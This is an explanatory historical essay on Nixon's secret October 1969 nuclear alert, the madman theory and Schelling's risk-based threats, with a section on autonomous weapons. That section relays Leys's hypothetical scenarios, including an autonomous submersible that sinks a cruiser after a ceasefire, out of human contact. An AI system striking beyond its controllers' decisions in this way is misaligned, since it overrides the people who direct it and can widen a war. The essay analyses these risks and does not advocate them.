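# Unpredictable military responses in a crisis: Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert and autonomous weapons

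## How threats and signals work in a crisis, and what autonomous weapons are

When a state's nuclear-armed bombers take off during a dispute, the rival government has to work out why. The flight may be a signal, which is an action meant to influence what a rival believes about the state's intentions or resolve. It may also be the first step of an attack, or a mistake such as a badly timed exercise or a misunderstood order. These can look much alike on radar, but each calls for a different response.

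Some leaders have deliberately made their intentions hard to guess. In October 1969, President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping that Moscow would notice and not know how far he might go. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether such unpredictability wins concessions or mainly adds danger. Weapons that pick their own targets complicate the argument, because a machine can move or fire without anyone intending it as a signal.

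### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. One makes a demand and threatens war if the other refuses. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so if the target refuses, the threatening state would do better to let the matter drop. The threat has a credibility problem because the target can work this out in advance, and so has good reason to think the punishment, though enormous, will never come.

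The analyst Daniel Ellsberg and the economist Thomas Schelling each proposed an answer. Both belonged to a circle of strategists around Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied nuclear war. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed text of a lecture from March 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg noted that Hitler, who appeared irrational, may not have been pretending.

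### The madman strategy

Later that month, Ellsberg devoted a lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", to the appearance of irrationality. The political scientist Roseanne McManus calls it the first and most complete statement of the idea in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). Ellsberg described two ways that madness can help a blackmailer. He can seem so erratic that he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be consistent but want strange things, for example because he does not mind the losses a war would bring or cannot bear anything short of total victory. Either way, a sane opponent, who does mind the losses, has a reason to give in.

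Ellsberg did not recommend any of this. He told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and he doubted that Nixon had taken anything from it.

H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his memoir that Nixon called his own version the Madman Theory and wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that "I might do anything to stop the war". As Haldeman described the plan, aides would let slip that nobody could restrain Nixon when he was angry, and that "he has his hand on the nuclear button". Nixon expected that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

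Nixon learned the idea from other politicians, according to the historian Jeffrey Kimball in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* They included the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose rashness Nixon admired because it frightened people, and Dwight Eisenhower, under whom Nixon served as vice president. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through the Indian prime minister in 1953, had played a decisive part in ending the Korean War. Nixon took this lesson to heart, though the evidence for it is poor. *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might Be Crazy"* (Burr and Kimball, 2015) reports that State Department officials searched the files in 1965 and found no record of so specific a threat.

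In 1957 Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, saw a problem with being unpredictable. If a government refuses to say when it would fight, its enemy may conclude that it would not fight at all. Kissinger changed his mind in office, and by 1972 he was telling a Pentagon official that the other side should think "we might be 'crazy'".

### The threat that leaves something to chance

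Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, described another way around the credibility problem. Nobody believes a person in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip us both over." But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other passenger has reason to worry. A state can similarly raise a risk of war that neither side fully controls. This threat can work if the rival believes that war might happen, even if it doesn't believe the state would choose war.

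The risk of war needed to make a target yield can be small. Suppose the target would lose 10 units by yielding, 1,000 in a war, and nothing if it refused and no war followed. If refusing carries a probability *p* of war, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 × *p*. This exceeds 10 when *p* is above 1%, so yielding is then the better choice. Schelling's general formula gives the same threshold. It divides the loss the target avoids if it refuses and no war follows (10) by the sum of that amount and the additional loss from war compared with yielding (990), which is 10/1,000, or 1%. At these stakes, Ellsberg's blackmailer, who is "at least 1% likely to do anything", poses roughly the minimum risk needed to make the target yield.

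This works only if the target perceives the risk. If the true risk is 3% but the target estimates it at 0.5%, it compares an expected loss of 5 from refusing with a certain loss of 10 from conceding. It therefore refuses, and both sides continue to face the 3% risk.

Yielding also has to end the risk, because the target responds to how much its own choice changes the danger. If the chance of war stayed at 3% whatever the target did, it would lose 30 on average by refusing and nearly 40 by yielding, since it would give up 10 and still face the same chance of war.

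Schelling's ideal device met both requirements. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner tells the target the odds and demonstrates that only compliance will stop the wheel. With real military moves, the target isn't told the odds of war and may not know what would make the moves stop.

Threatening only a small risk of war also protects the threatener. Some threats fail however large they are, because the message does not get through or because the target has motives nobody guessed. Say that this happens one time in ten, that the threatener gains 10 if the threat succeeds, and that it too would lose 1,000 in a war. A threat of certain war then loses it 91 on average. A threat that carries a risk of just over 1% gains it about 8, and a threat that carries a risk above 9% is not worth making.

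Those figures apply only if the danger begins when the target refuses, but it often begins earlier. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing his gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what is happening. This problem is worse when a threat is meant to make a rival do something than when it is meant to stop him from starting something, because the threatener usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the rival acts. A 1% risk of war per week adds up to almost 10% over ten weeks.

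A peaceful ending proves little about how dangerous a crisis was. Schelling compares a state that provokes a crisis and gets away with it to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has learned nothing about whether the next round is safe. A peaceful ending does not show that there was a real danger either, so anyone who thinks a particular alert was dangerous has to show what could have gone wrong.

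This only partly supports the madman strategy. Schelling thought that a reputation for perfect rationality could be a handicap, and McManus counts him with Ellsberg among the early theorists of perceived madness. But he was skeptical of the common advice to "keep the enemy guessing". A leader who announces that he may or may not strike has admitted that the decision is still his, and the enemy can reasonably guess that he will prefer to live. In Schelling's view, uncertainty helps when it concerns events that nobody fully controls, and doubt about the leader's own motives does not have the same effect. An alert can create both kinds of doubt, because it displays the leader's temper and also puts armed aircraft into the air, where accidents happen.

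### Costly signals and the routes to escalation

Threats are easy to make, and a sane leader can sound as wild as a mad one, so much of the later theory concerns costly signals. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of cost. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money up front that he cannot recover whether or not he fights, as when he mobilises troops. Slantchev objects that military moves do both, so treating mobilisation only as an expense understates its strength as a signal.

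Secrecy weakens one of these mechanisms because voters cannot punish a president for abandoning an alert they never heard about. A secret alert therefore has to persuade a rival mainly through the effort and risk it can see.

A crisis can worsen in several ways. In deliberate escalation, a leader chooses to raise the level of threat or violence and understands how the rival will take it. In inadvertent escalation, a leader chooses to act but does not foresee the effect. For example, he sends bombers up as a warning, and the rival takes them for an attack and readies its own missiles. Accidental escalation starts with an event that no leader intended, such as a malfunction or an officer firing without authority. Schelling's phrase "inadvertent war" covers both misreadings and accidents. That suits his argument, because either can supply the element of chance, but the remedies differ, since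 a clearer message might prevent a misreading but would not fix a broken sensor.

Misreading matters most when each side thinks it would gain by shooting first. Strategists speak of crisis stability when neither side has a strong reason to do so. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, another RAND paper (Schelling, 1958), examined whether two rational players could lose that stability because each one's fear of attack increased the other's. Ellsberg raised the same worry in the lecture series that included his talk on madness. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts*, he warned that Moscow might attack if Khrushchev came to see some probability of an American first strike. This is a problem for the madman strategy, because an enemy who thinks a leader is capable of anything will also think him capable of striking first.

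### Autonomous weapons and advisory software

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Another common definition, from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, asks where the human stands in relation to the decision to fire. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, sets the two side by side:

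| Position of the human | Who selects and engages the target | Does the directive count it as autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person | No |
| On the loop | The machine, while a supervisor can override it | Yes |
| Out of the loop | The machine, with no one able to override it | Yes |

Some of these weapons are old. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, has a setting in which it finds and fires at them automatically, because a missile could destroy the ship before a sailor approved the shot. The CAPTOR mine lies under water until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy vessel, then releases a torpedo.

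The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to classifying weapons by a person's place in the control loop. It argues that people and computers divide up the work of a mission, and that the division shifts as the mission goes on. That probably describes how forces operate. In a crisis, though, the rival will badly want to know whether a person could have stopped the shot. It usually cannot tell from outside; a Phalanx, for example, looks the same in manual or automatic mode.

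Software that only advises commanders is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything. For example, Leys describes a research concept for air combat in which a battle-management program recommends courses of action and a human commander chooses among them.

A machine can still shape the decision when a human is in the loop, because people often accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This is known as automation bias. Leys points to the American Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on friendly forces during the Iraq War, whose operators had learned in training to trust the system's software. The case suggests automation bias but does not isolate it, because the operators also had very little time to decide. It does show that a human in the loop may add less judgement than the phrase implies.

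### Leader, organisation and machine

A rival's behaviour can therefore be hard to predict for largely unrelated reasons. The leader may be volatile or pretending to be, and the madman strategy requires no other source of unpredictability.

The military organisation is another source of uncertainty, even under a calm leader. Schelling observed that a decision taken quickly in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished. A subordinate with delegated authority may also make the decision, and might not choose what the president would have chosen. An alert gives more people more orders to carry out in less time, so it increases this uncertainty whether or not the leader wants that.

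Leys argues that autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable, partly by design, because an enemy could exploit a fully predictable weapon. Two rival systems may also interact in ways that neither side tested. He compares this to the stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs may trigger each other's selling faster than any human can follow.

Leys invents several scenarios to show what this might do in a crisis. They illustrate mechanisms and don't indicate how likely each one is. In one, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Moscow blames a fault in the targeting software, which no outsider can check. The doubt might give everyone an excuse to step back, or Turkey's allies might decide that they must respond regardless. In another, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, then loses contact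 with the submersibles. The two sides agree a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles sinks a cruiser anyway. China breaks off the talks because it has found that a settlement with Washington does not stop the attacks.

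## What Nixon ordered in October 1969 and what the forces did

Nixon ordered the October 1969 alert in place of an attack on North Vietnam that he had threatened for months and then called off. Historians dispute what he hoped to gain from the alert, and some connect it with China rather than Vietnam. The orders are now mostly public, though, and can be traced from the White House to the bombers and ships.

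### The threats of 1969 and the shelved attack

When Nixon took office in January 1969, American and North Vietnamese negotiators in Paris were making no progress. Nixon thought the Soviet Union could change that. He told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets had great influence on the North Vietnamese and supplied 85 percent of their weapons, according to one of the documents in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002).

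Within weeks the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed forces, had drawn up a list of ways to make Hanoi fear escalation. The most drastic was to prepare, or pretend to prepare, for nuclear war against the North, perhaps by sending weapons experts to the Far East. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, forwarded the list to Kissinger but wrote that he thought the disadvantages outweighed the chance of progress in the Paris peace talks.

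In April Nixon chose a quieter bluff. The navy began practising mine-laying in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect its main port, Haiphong, to be mined next. Hanoi did not give way, but two investigators for a Senate committee learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the area. According to Burr and Kimball, they suspected that Nixon was about to widen the war, and the committee's chairman raised the matter with Laird.

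In July Nixon added a deadline, asking Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to warn Hanoi that he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" if the talks had produced no solution by 1 November. In August he told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had contacts in Hanoi, "I don't make idle threats."

The plan behind the warnings began in July, when naval officers drafted an operation to mine Haiphong, code-named Duck Hook. Kissinger's staff later added the bombing of cities and industry. A paper of 13 September also included nuclear strikes on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos and on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time that Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options in writing.

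Duck Hook also included an early version of the October alert. In a memorandum from late July or early August, Kissinger proposed putting American nuclear forces on heightened alert when the attack began, to show resolve and to prepare for whatever followed. At that stage, the alert was meant to accompany actual bombing.

On 27 September, Nixon telephoned Kissinger, as the two men had arranged, while Kissinger was meeting Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Nixon's message for Dobrynin was that a train "had just left the station". The image suggests something that nobody can stop, which is the kind of threat Schelling recommended, but Nixon could still call off the action he was threatening, and he did so in October.

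One reason was the anti-war movement, which had called a nationwide protest, the Moratorium, for 15 October and further demonstrations for mid-November. Nixon did not want an attack to look like a response to the protests, and he feared how two weeks of bombing would affect the November crowds. He asked Kissinger whether they could strike before 15 October. Kissinger said they could, but that it would "confuse" the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". Although Nixon wanted to seem capable of anything, he found it awkward to strike before the date he had announced.

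Laird gave Nixon other reasons to abandon the attack in a severe critique of the Joint Chiefs' version, which he sent on 8 October. He argued that the Chiefs had not shown the attack would be decisive, that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, and that damage to foreign ships could lead to a confrontation with the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), an introduction to a documentary film, credits the protesters with forcing Nixon to abandon his plans. The documents support a more modest claim, that the protests clearly influenced Nixon but Laird's arguments probably did too.

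### The order

Nixon raised the idea of an alert with Laird on the evening of 6 October. The next day Kissinger told Colonel Alexander Haig, his military assistant, that the president wanted measures that would show the Soviets that American strategic forces were increasing their readiness. Haig set out what followed in *Memorandum From the Senior Military Assistant, National Security Council Staff (Haig)*, drafted on 13 October.

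The Pentagon first responded with a summary of an East Coast air-defence exercise it had already approved. Haig rejected this and gave his counterpart in Laird's office, Colonel Robert Pursley, six criteria for the actions. The Soviets had to be able to notice them and find them unusual and significant, but not threatening. The actions also could not cost much, require allies' agreement, interfere with essential missions or run much risk of becoming public.

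Pursley sent back seven options on 8 October. Kissinger recommended five, and Nixon approved them the next day. On 10 October, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cabled the senior commanders that "higher authority" wanted to test American readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union. The test was to begin on 13 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* dates this cable to 19 October, which cannot be right because the alert had been running for almost a week by then.

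Wheeler did not tell the commanders what the test was for. Kissinger had asked for a plan that would convince Moscow that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". Nixon had given Hanoi a deadline of 1 November, but an officer reading Wheeler's cable would have learned only about a possible clash with the Soviets.

### Discernible but not threatening

The central instruction, repeated in nearly every order, was that actions should be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening", as Laird put it to Nixon in the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969). This was hard to follow because commanders had to look more ready to fight without looking as if they were about to. The outline plan attached to Laird's memorandum assumes that the actions will also "be readily apparent to Soviets as increased US readiness for confrontation".

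A Pentagon paper on the pros and cons of the seven options suggests that the planners saw Soviet confusion as useful, as long as the Soviets stayed worried. Haig passed it to Kissinger with an earlier memorandum of the same title, written for a meeting with Nixon on 10 October. The paper lists as advantages of radio silence that it was "possibly alarming in significance" and "could be puzzling for long period". An advantage of sending submarines to sea was that the Soviets could not determine their destination or mission. The disadvantages of radio silence included the risk that Soviet reconnaissance might find no other preparations and expose the silence as "a sham".

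Pentagon planners were more cautious about actions that could lead to shooting. More reconnaissance flights around the edge of the Soviet Union would have been easy to detect, and the paper predicts that Moscow would have considered them "very significant". But it also warns that the Soviets would have been more likely to shoot an aircraft down. Admiral John McCain, the commander in the Pacific, gave similar advice when Wheeler asked him for ideas, and the Pentagon left the extra flights out.

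Wheeler's cables also told commanders not to change their DEFCON, the numbered level of American forces' readiness for war. Commanders were to leave operations in Southeast Asia unchanged too, so the forces fighting North Vietnam would give no sign that anything was about to change.

Under the outline plan, the first measures were to continue until American intelligence found that the Soviets had noticed, or until 25 October at the latest. The Joint Chiefs later moved the end to 30 October. Schelling's roulette wheel puts pressure on its target because the target can stop it by complying, but this alert was due to end by a fixed date whether or not Moscow or Hanoi gave way. It could therefore coerce anyone only as a warning of something worse after 1 November.

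### What the forces did

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, stopped its training flights at 8 a.m. Omaha time on 13 October and began to put more bombers on ground alert. Crews on ground alert lived beside their aircraft for a week at a time and had to be ready to take off within 15 minutes, according to Air & Space Magazine. Other commands followed on 15 October. The planners had staggered the start so that Moscow would see readiness rise over several days.

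SAC left its land-based missiles out. They were always on high alert, so there was little more they could do that anyone would notice.

On 15 October Wheeler proposed a second phase in a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1969). It would increase the "intensity of signals received by the Soviets". The White House approved all of it two days later. The table lists the main measures of both phases. Most of the middle column comes from the Pentagon's paper of pros and cons, and the last column adds an interpretation that might have worried a cautious Soviet officer.

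| Measure | How the Soviets could notice | A worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training flights | Far fewer aircraft in the air, probably within a day | Mechanics are preparing the aircraft for combat |
| Radio silence | A sudden drop in military transmissions | The forces are hiding a movement |
| More bombers on ground alert | Changes at air bases over several days, especially if crews load nuclear weapons | The bombers could leave at very short notice |
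| Missile submarines sent to sea | Observers on shore see them leave | They are moving to firing positions, or escaping an expected attack on their ports |
| Destroyers following Soviet merchant ships | The merchant crews see them and report home | The United States is about to blockade North Vietnam |
| Unscheduled naval movements in the Gulf of Aden | Warships leave port early and cancel visits | A crisis has begun that Moscow does not yet know about |

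Each measure on its own has an innocent explanation. Air forces stop flying to repair aircraft, and fleets practise radio silence. The planners relied on the combination, because several unusual activities at once around the world would be hard to explain as routine.

The Department of Defense's *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) lists orders for the second phase. Two aircraft carriers, the *Forrestal* and the *Franklin D. Roosevelt*, were to go silent, steam 400 to 500 miles at high speed, transmit several messages, and go silent again. Near the Gulf of Aden, the destroyer *Rich* was to leave Djibouti early, and the *Furse* was to refuel in Mombasa and sail at once to join it. If anyone asked why, the explanation was to be "operational requirements".

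On 20 October the destroyer *Orleck* intercepted the Soviet merchant ship *Svirsk* and began shadowing it. The destroyer's small helicopter drone filmed the Soviet crew as they noticed what was happening. Two days later, after the Soviet navy had noticed the ships in the Gulf of Aden, Wheeler reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to continue the exercise there.

The alert did not rise as steadily as the planners intended. Bomber crews lose skills if they stop flying, and the air force also needed to train crews for Vietnam, so the Joint Chiefs allowed some training flights to resume from 17 October. SAC stopped flying again around 24 or 25 October. From outside, it could have looked as if the crisis had eased for a week and then returned.

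### Giant Lance

Nuclear-armed B-52s flew during the last days of the alert, in an operation SAC called Giant Lance. According to Burr and Kimball, SAC assigned the operation to the 92nd Strategic Aerospace Wing in a cable of 23 October. The bombers were to fly an orbit called Eielson East, over eastern Alaska near Eielson Air Force Base, starting late on 26 October. SAC's history dates the flights to 27–30 October, so the operation lasted a little over three days.

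The flights came from a set of nuclear alerts that SAC had prepared in the late 1960s for a president to choose from in a crisis. The set included several bomber orbits. The Department of Defense list specified the "show of force" option for the Eielson East orbit alone, "with nuclear weapons". According to the list, the orbit provided for six B-52s and did not require them to fly over Canada. This kept the operation within Haig's criteria, since flights over Canada would have meant asking an ally.

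Giant Lance was the name for the bomber flights within the alert. The orders provided for six bombers at a time to circle over the side of Alaska farther from the Soviet Union, where they were on display but not flying towards their targets. Popular accounts often use the name for the whole alert or date Giant Lance from 10 October, when there were no such flights. Others describe eighteen bombers heading for the Soviet Union across the polar ice, but eighteen may be the total number of aircraft that took turns.

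The flights carried real weapons, however, which was unusual by 1969. For years SAC had kept armed B-52s in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. Such flights lasted many hours and required mid-air refuelling. In January 1966 one B-52 left North Carolina, refuelled twice and orbited near Turkey, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. During its third refuelling it collided with the tanker and broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares. More than 1,600 air force personnel worked on the clean-up.

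Two of the bombs had scattered radioactive material over farmland, and Spain closed its airspace to American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. The airborne alert still continued until 1968, when another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland and spread the contents of its bombs over the ice. The routine flights ended after that crash, which Collison (2016) describes in a blog post on the programme as one accident too many.

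Neither crash set off a nuclear explosion, and the main harm was contamination. An accident can be more dangerous in a crisis, because someone has to work out what caused it. Thule had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. If the bomber had destroyed it, officers in the United States might have wondered for a while whether an attack had begun. A crash during Giant Lance would have presented commanders with a similar problem. Wheeler had told them to prepare for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union, and they did not know that the alert was for show.

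No accident or near-launch is on record for the October 1969 alert. The chance of a crash was probably small, since six bombers flying for three days did far less flying than years of continuous flights would involve. Still, the planners' decisions seem inconsistent. They rejected reconnaissance flights that the Soviets might shoot down, then accepted the Giant Lance bomber flights, which were of a type that the United States had given up less than two years earlier because the aircraft kept crashing.

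### The overlap with a nuclear war exercise

The best-documented danger came from a clash of schedules rather than from flying. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, its annual rehearsal of nuclear war, for the same fortnight. This was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise making decisions and sending messages while the forces stay put. *JCS Exercise*, a memorandum to Kissinger (Behr, 1969), describes it as a test of plans for rising world tension, then for general war and its aftermath, to run from 15 to 23 October.

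Intelligence officials saw how the High Heels exercise and the alert might look together to the Soviets. High Heels would produce practice messages about the use of nuclear weapons. Normally the Soviets could check such messages against what American forces were doing and see nothing unusual. This time they would see bombers on alert, fleets gone silent and training flights stopped all over the world. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a threatening practice message, combined with these actions, "could cause a hazardous situation". The exercise's messages might also delay real ones about how the Soviets were reacting.

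This would have been a fairly pure case of inadvertent escalation. Every order would have been deliberate and none hostile. The danger would have come from Soviet analysts drawing a sensible conclusion from two sets of evidence that happened to coincide.

Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused. Burr and Kimball report that Laird then limited the High Heels exercise to officials in the Washington area and left out the commanders in the field. It counts in the system's favour that staff caught the conflict between the alert and the exercise, but they had to deal with it in a hurry, because the Joint Staff raised it formally on 13 October, the day the alert began. The planners of High Heels could not have allowed for an alert that Nixon had ordered only a week before.

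Haig was less concerned about the overlap. He thought small changes could make the two events compatible and that the exercise could serve as a cover story. General Andrew Goodpaster, the American commander in Europe, had warned that NATO allies would soon ask which forces were involved, who had given the orders and why. Haig proposed telling them that the halt in flying was an extra part of High Heels. If that story had reached Moscow, the Soviets would have had a good reason to ignore the signal.

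Although the High Heels exercise had been reduced, it still complicated the CIA's search for signs of a response near the end of the alert. In *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), the agency's analysts noted that Soviet awareness of the exercise made the reasons for Soviet movements harder to judge.

### How the military changed the orders

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), the political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri found that officials resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored or only partly carried out others, and carried out still others more vigorously when that suited the commanders. They describe the alert as "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. Many of its details reflected the interests of the military and of lower-level officials as much as Nixon's strategy.

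The Pentagon's resistance is clear in the documents. It first offered an exercise that was already scheduled, an old bureaucratic trick that caused a day's delay. It then held back two of the five measures that Nixon had approved on 9 October, citing their cost and wider implications. One was the shadowing of Soviet merchant ships, which went ahead only after Kissinger and Haig pressed for it. The other was the dispersal of bombers and interceptors, with their nuclear weapons, to other military bases. Haig was still asking for this in mid-October, but it is missing from SAC's part of the second-phase list. Instead, SAC had orders to load weapons onto as many additional aircraft as it could without moving them.

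Giant Lance may be an example of the opposite tendency. Airborne alert was not among the seven options Pursley sent to the White House. It appeared about a week later, after Wheeler asked his commanders to suggest more measures. Burr and Kimball note that General Bruce Holloway, the head of SAC, was among those who sent ideas. The White House approved the flights, but the idea for this best-known part of Nixon's alert seems to have come from the military, and SAC already had a plan for it.

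An outside observer could misread such a signal. A Soviet analyst who asked why Nixon had armed bombers flying over Alaska but had not dispersed the rest might have looked for a strategy behind the difference, when much of it arose because one command had a plan ready and another office had objected to an expense.

Secrecy widened the gap between what Nixon ordered and what the forces did. On 13 October Haig complained that the main problem was "the failure of all concerned to understand" the urgency of the measures and the reasons for them, but the White House had not told the commanders the reasons. SAC's historian later recorded that the command received no information about the alert's "origin or purpose". Its officers guessed that the alert was related to the Vietnam talks and a speech Nixon was due to give on 3 November.

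People who do not know what a signal is for cannot easily judge which changes would spoil it or make it dangerous. They can follow a rule such as "discernible but not threatening", but must guess how it applies to cases its author did not foresee. Sagan and Suri concluded that the alert produced "the worst of all worlds", because it was both ineffective and dangerous. The High Heels overlap and the return of armed flights are good evidence that the risk was real, though they do not show that it was large.

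Officials were still unsure about the risk after the alert had started. Laird's staff gave him a list of questions for a meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 20 October, a week before the armed flights. The questions, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces, included whether the Soviets or North Vietnamese were picking up the tests, what risks remained and whether those risks were "manageable".

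Kissinger thought the alert was unlikely to work. That same morning he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was a 30 percent chance of success. Less than an hour and a half later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that "something we are doing" had a 10 percent chance. "It has no business succeeding," he said, "but it may." He spoke cryptically both times, but the State Department's editors, in their notes to Wheeler's memorandum, take him to mean the alert.

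On 28 October the Joint Chiefs ordered all commands to return to normal early on 30 October. Nixon's 1 November deadline passed without the attack he had threatened. In a 6 November letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, Wheeler told Laird that it was hard to measure the operation's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown". He suggested that next time at least he, Laird and the senior commanders should be told the goals.

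## How Moscow, Beijing and historians read the alert

American intelligence found little sign that the October 1969 alert worried Soviet leaders. The Soviet navy reacted to some of the ships, but in 2015 Burr and Kimball knew of no Soviet evidence that Moscow was aware of the alert as a whole. China put its own forces on alert in the same fortnight, most likely because it feared a Soviet attack. Historians still disagree about whether Nixon wanted to frighten Moscow over Vietnam or over China.

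### What American intelligence saw

Early in the alert, Kissinger told the intelligence agencies to watch for Soviet reactions. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) watched for two weeks, and the CIA summarised the results on 27 October. Censors have removed the descriptions of most of the moves they saw, because the information came largely from intercepted communications, but left in the CIA's comments, which show roughly what each entry was about.

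| Move | The CIA's comment |
|---|---|
| An action in the Far East, less than two hours after SAC's bombers stopped flying | Doubtful as a reaction, because it came so soon and seemed to be local |
| An action before American forces in Europe joined the alert | Probably interest in High Heels, the nuclear war exercise |
| Activity around the Sea of Japan | An American naval task force began operating there on 16 October, which was reason enough |
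| An activity that the censors have hidden completely | Possibly interest in the halt to flights by SAC, by American forces in Europe, or by both |
| A Chinese alert | Purpose unknown |
| Two Soviet missile ships turning back in the Red Sea on 21 October | Probably in part a reaction to three American ships, but in the context of a crisis in Somalia |

The CIA concluded that only one activity seemed "clearly related" to the alert, and censors have redacted which one. Even that activity might have been a response to High Heels, a NATO exercise in the Aegean called Deep Furrow, the task force in the Sea of Japan or tension in the Middle East. The CIA saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no nationwide halt to military activity, either of which it would have taken as a sign of acute concern. It found no trace of the alert in Soviet diplomacy or press.

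The Pentagon had relied on the combination of measures to impress Moscow, since each one had an innocent explanation. The movements of the two Soviet missile ships show how easily Moscow could have interpreted one measure separately from the rest. The ships were on their way to visit the Egyptian port of Safaga when they turned round, left the Red Sea and met other Soviet ships near the island of Socotra, off Somalia. The alert had sent three American ships to the Gulf of Aden, and the CIA was almost certain that the Soviets knew about them. But an assassin had killed Somalia's president on 15 October, and a coup followed on 21 October. The Soviet navy could easily have supposed that the Americans had come because of Somalia. If so, it reacted to the American ships without Moscow learning anything from them about Nixon's intentions.

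The CIA knew about the alert and was looking for reactions to it, yet it attributed most of what it saw to nearby events. Soviet analysts did not know that the American moves shared a purpose, so they had even more reason to explain each one separately.

Before the alert began, Brown (1969), writing for the DIA, predicted that the High Heels exercise would make it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to detect whether the Soviets had noticed the higher readiness. Brown recommended cancelling the exercise and thought that announcing the cancellation publicly would serve the aims of the real operation. The Pentagon kept a smaller version of High Heels instead.

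The CIA finished its summary just as Giant Lance's armed bomber flights were starting, so it contains almost nothing about Moscow's reaction to them. The DIA's *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969) covers the two days up to the afternoon of 28 October, when the bombers were in the air. It lists Soviet rocket forces, air defences, ground forces and diplomacy as normal. The Soviet navy was busier. One of its missile ships was following two American destroyers in the Sea of Japan, and an intelligence ship had left its post off Holy Loch, the American submarine base in Scotland, for the waters where the carrier *Yorktown* had been operating. Soviet ships were also watching American ships closely in the Mediterranean, but had started doing so during Deep Furrow.

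The DIA also assumed that the Soviets first viewed film from the satellite Cosmos 302 on 27 October, two days after the satellite came down. If Moscow needed such film to see what had changed at American air bases, it did not have the pictures until three days before the alert ended.

The Soviet Union did not raise its general readiness in response to the alert, but the reason is unclear. Soviet leaders may not have noticed the alert, may have noticed it and thought little of it, or may have worried and hidden their concern. The unchanged readiness still counts against the view that the alert came close to causing a war, because the usual fear is that one side's alert will set off the other's.

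### China's alert and the border crisis

"We do not know the purpose of the Chinese alert," the CIA wrote. It noted that the alert was under way when China and the Soviet Union opened border talks on 20 October, and that it coincided with press stories about an American readiness test. Reporters had based those stories partly on the *Yorktown* and the cruiser *Newport News* suddenly breaking off port visits. China might have been responding to Moscow, Washington, both, or something the CIA did not know about. A day later, the DIA reported no evidence linking the activity it had seen in communist Asia to the American tests.

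China had more reason to fear Moscow. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, in the Ussuri River, and Soviet forces retaliated by bombarding Chinese positions and storming the island. The Soviet Union had also doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the buildup may have been a precaution or part of a plan for a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear and missile plants.

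Over lunch with an American official in August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington raised the idea of attacking China's nuclear installations. Later that month, American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop its normal flying, and treated this stand-down as a possible prelude to an attack. In October, Washington stood down SAC's bombers as a signal. It wanted Moscow to see a show of resolve in the same measure that American analysts had recently taken as a warning of war.

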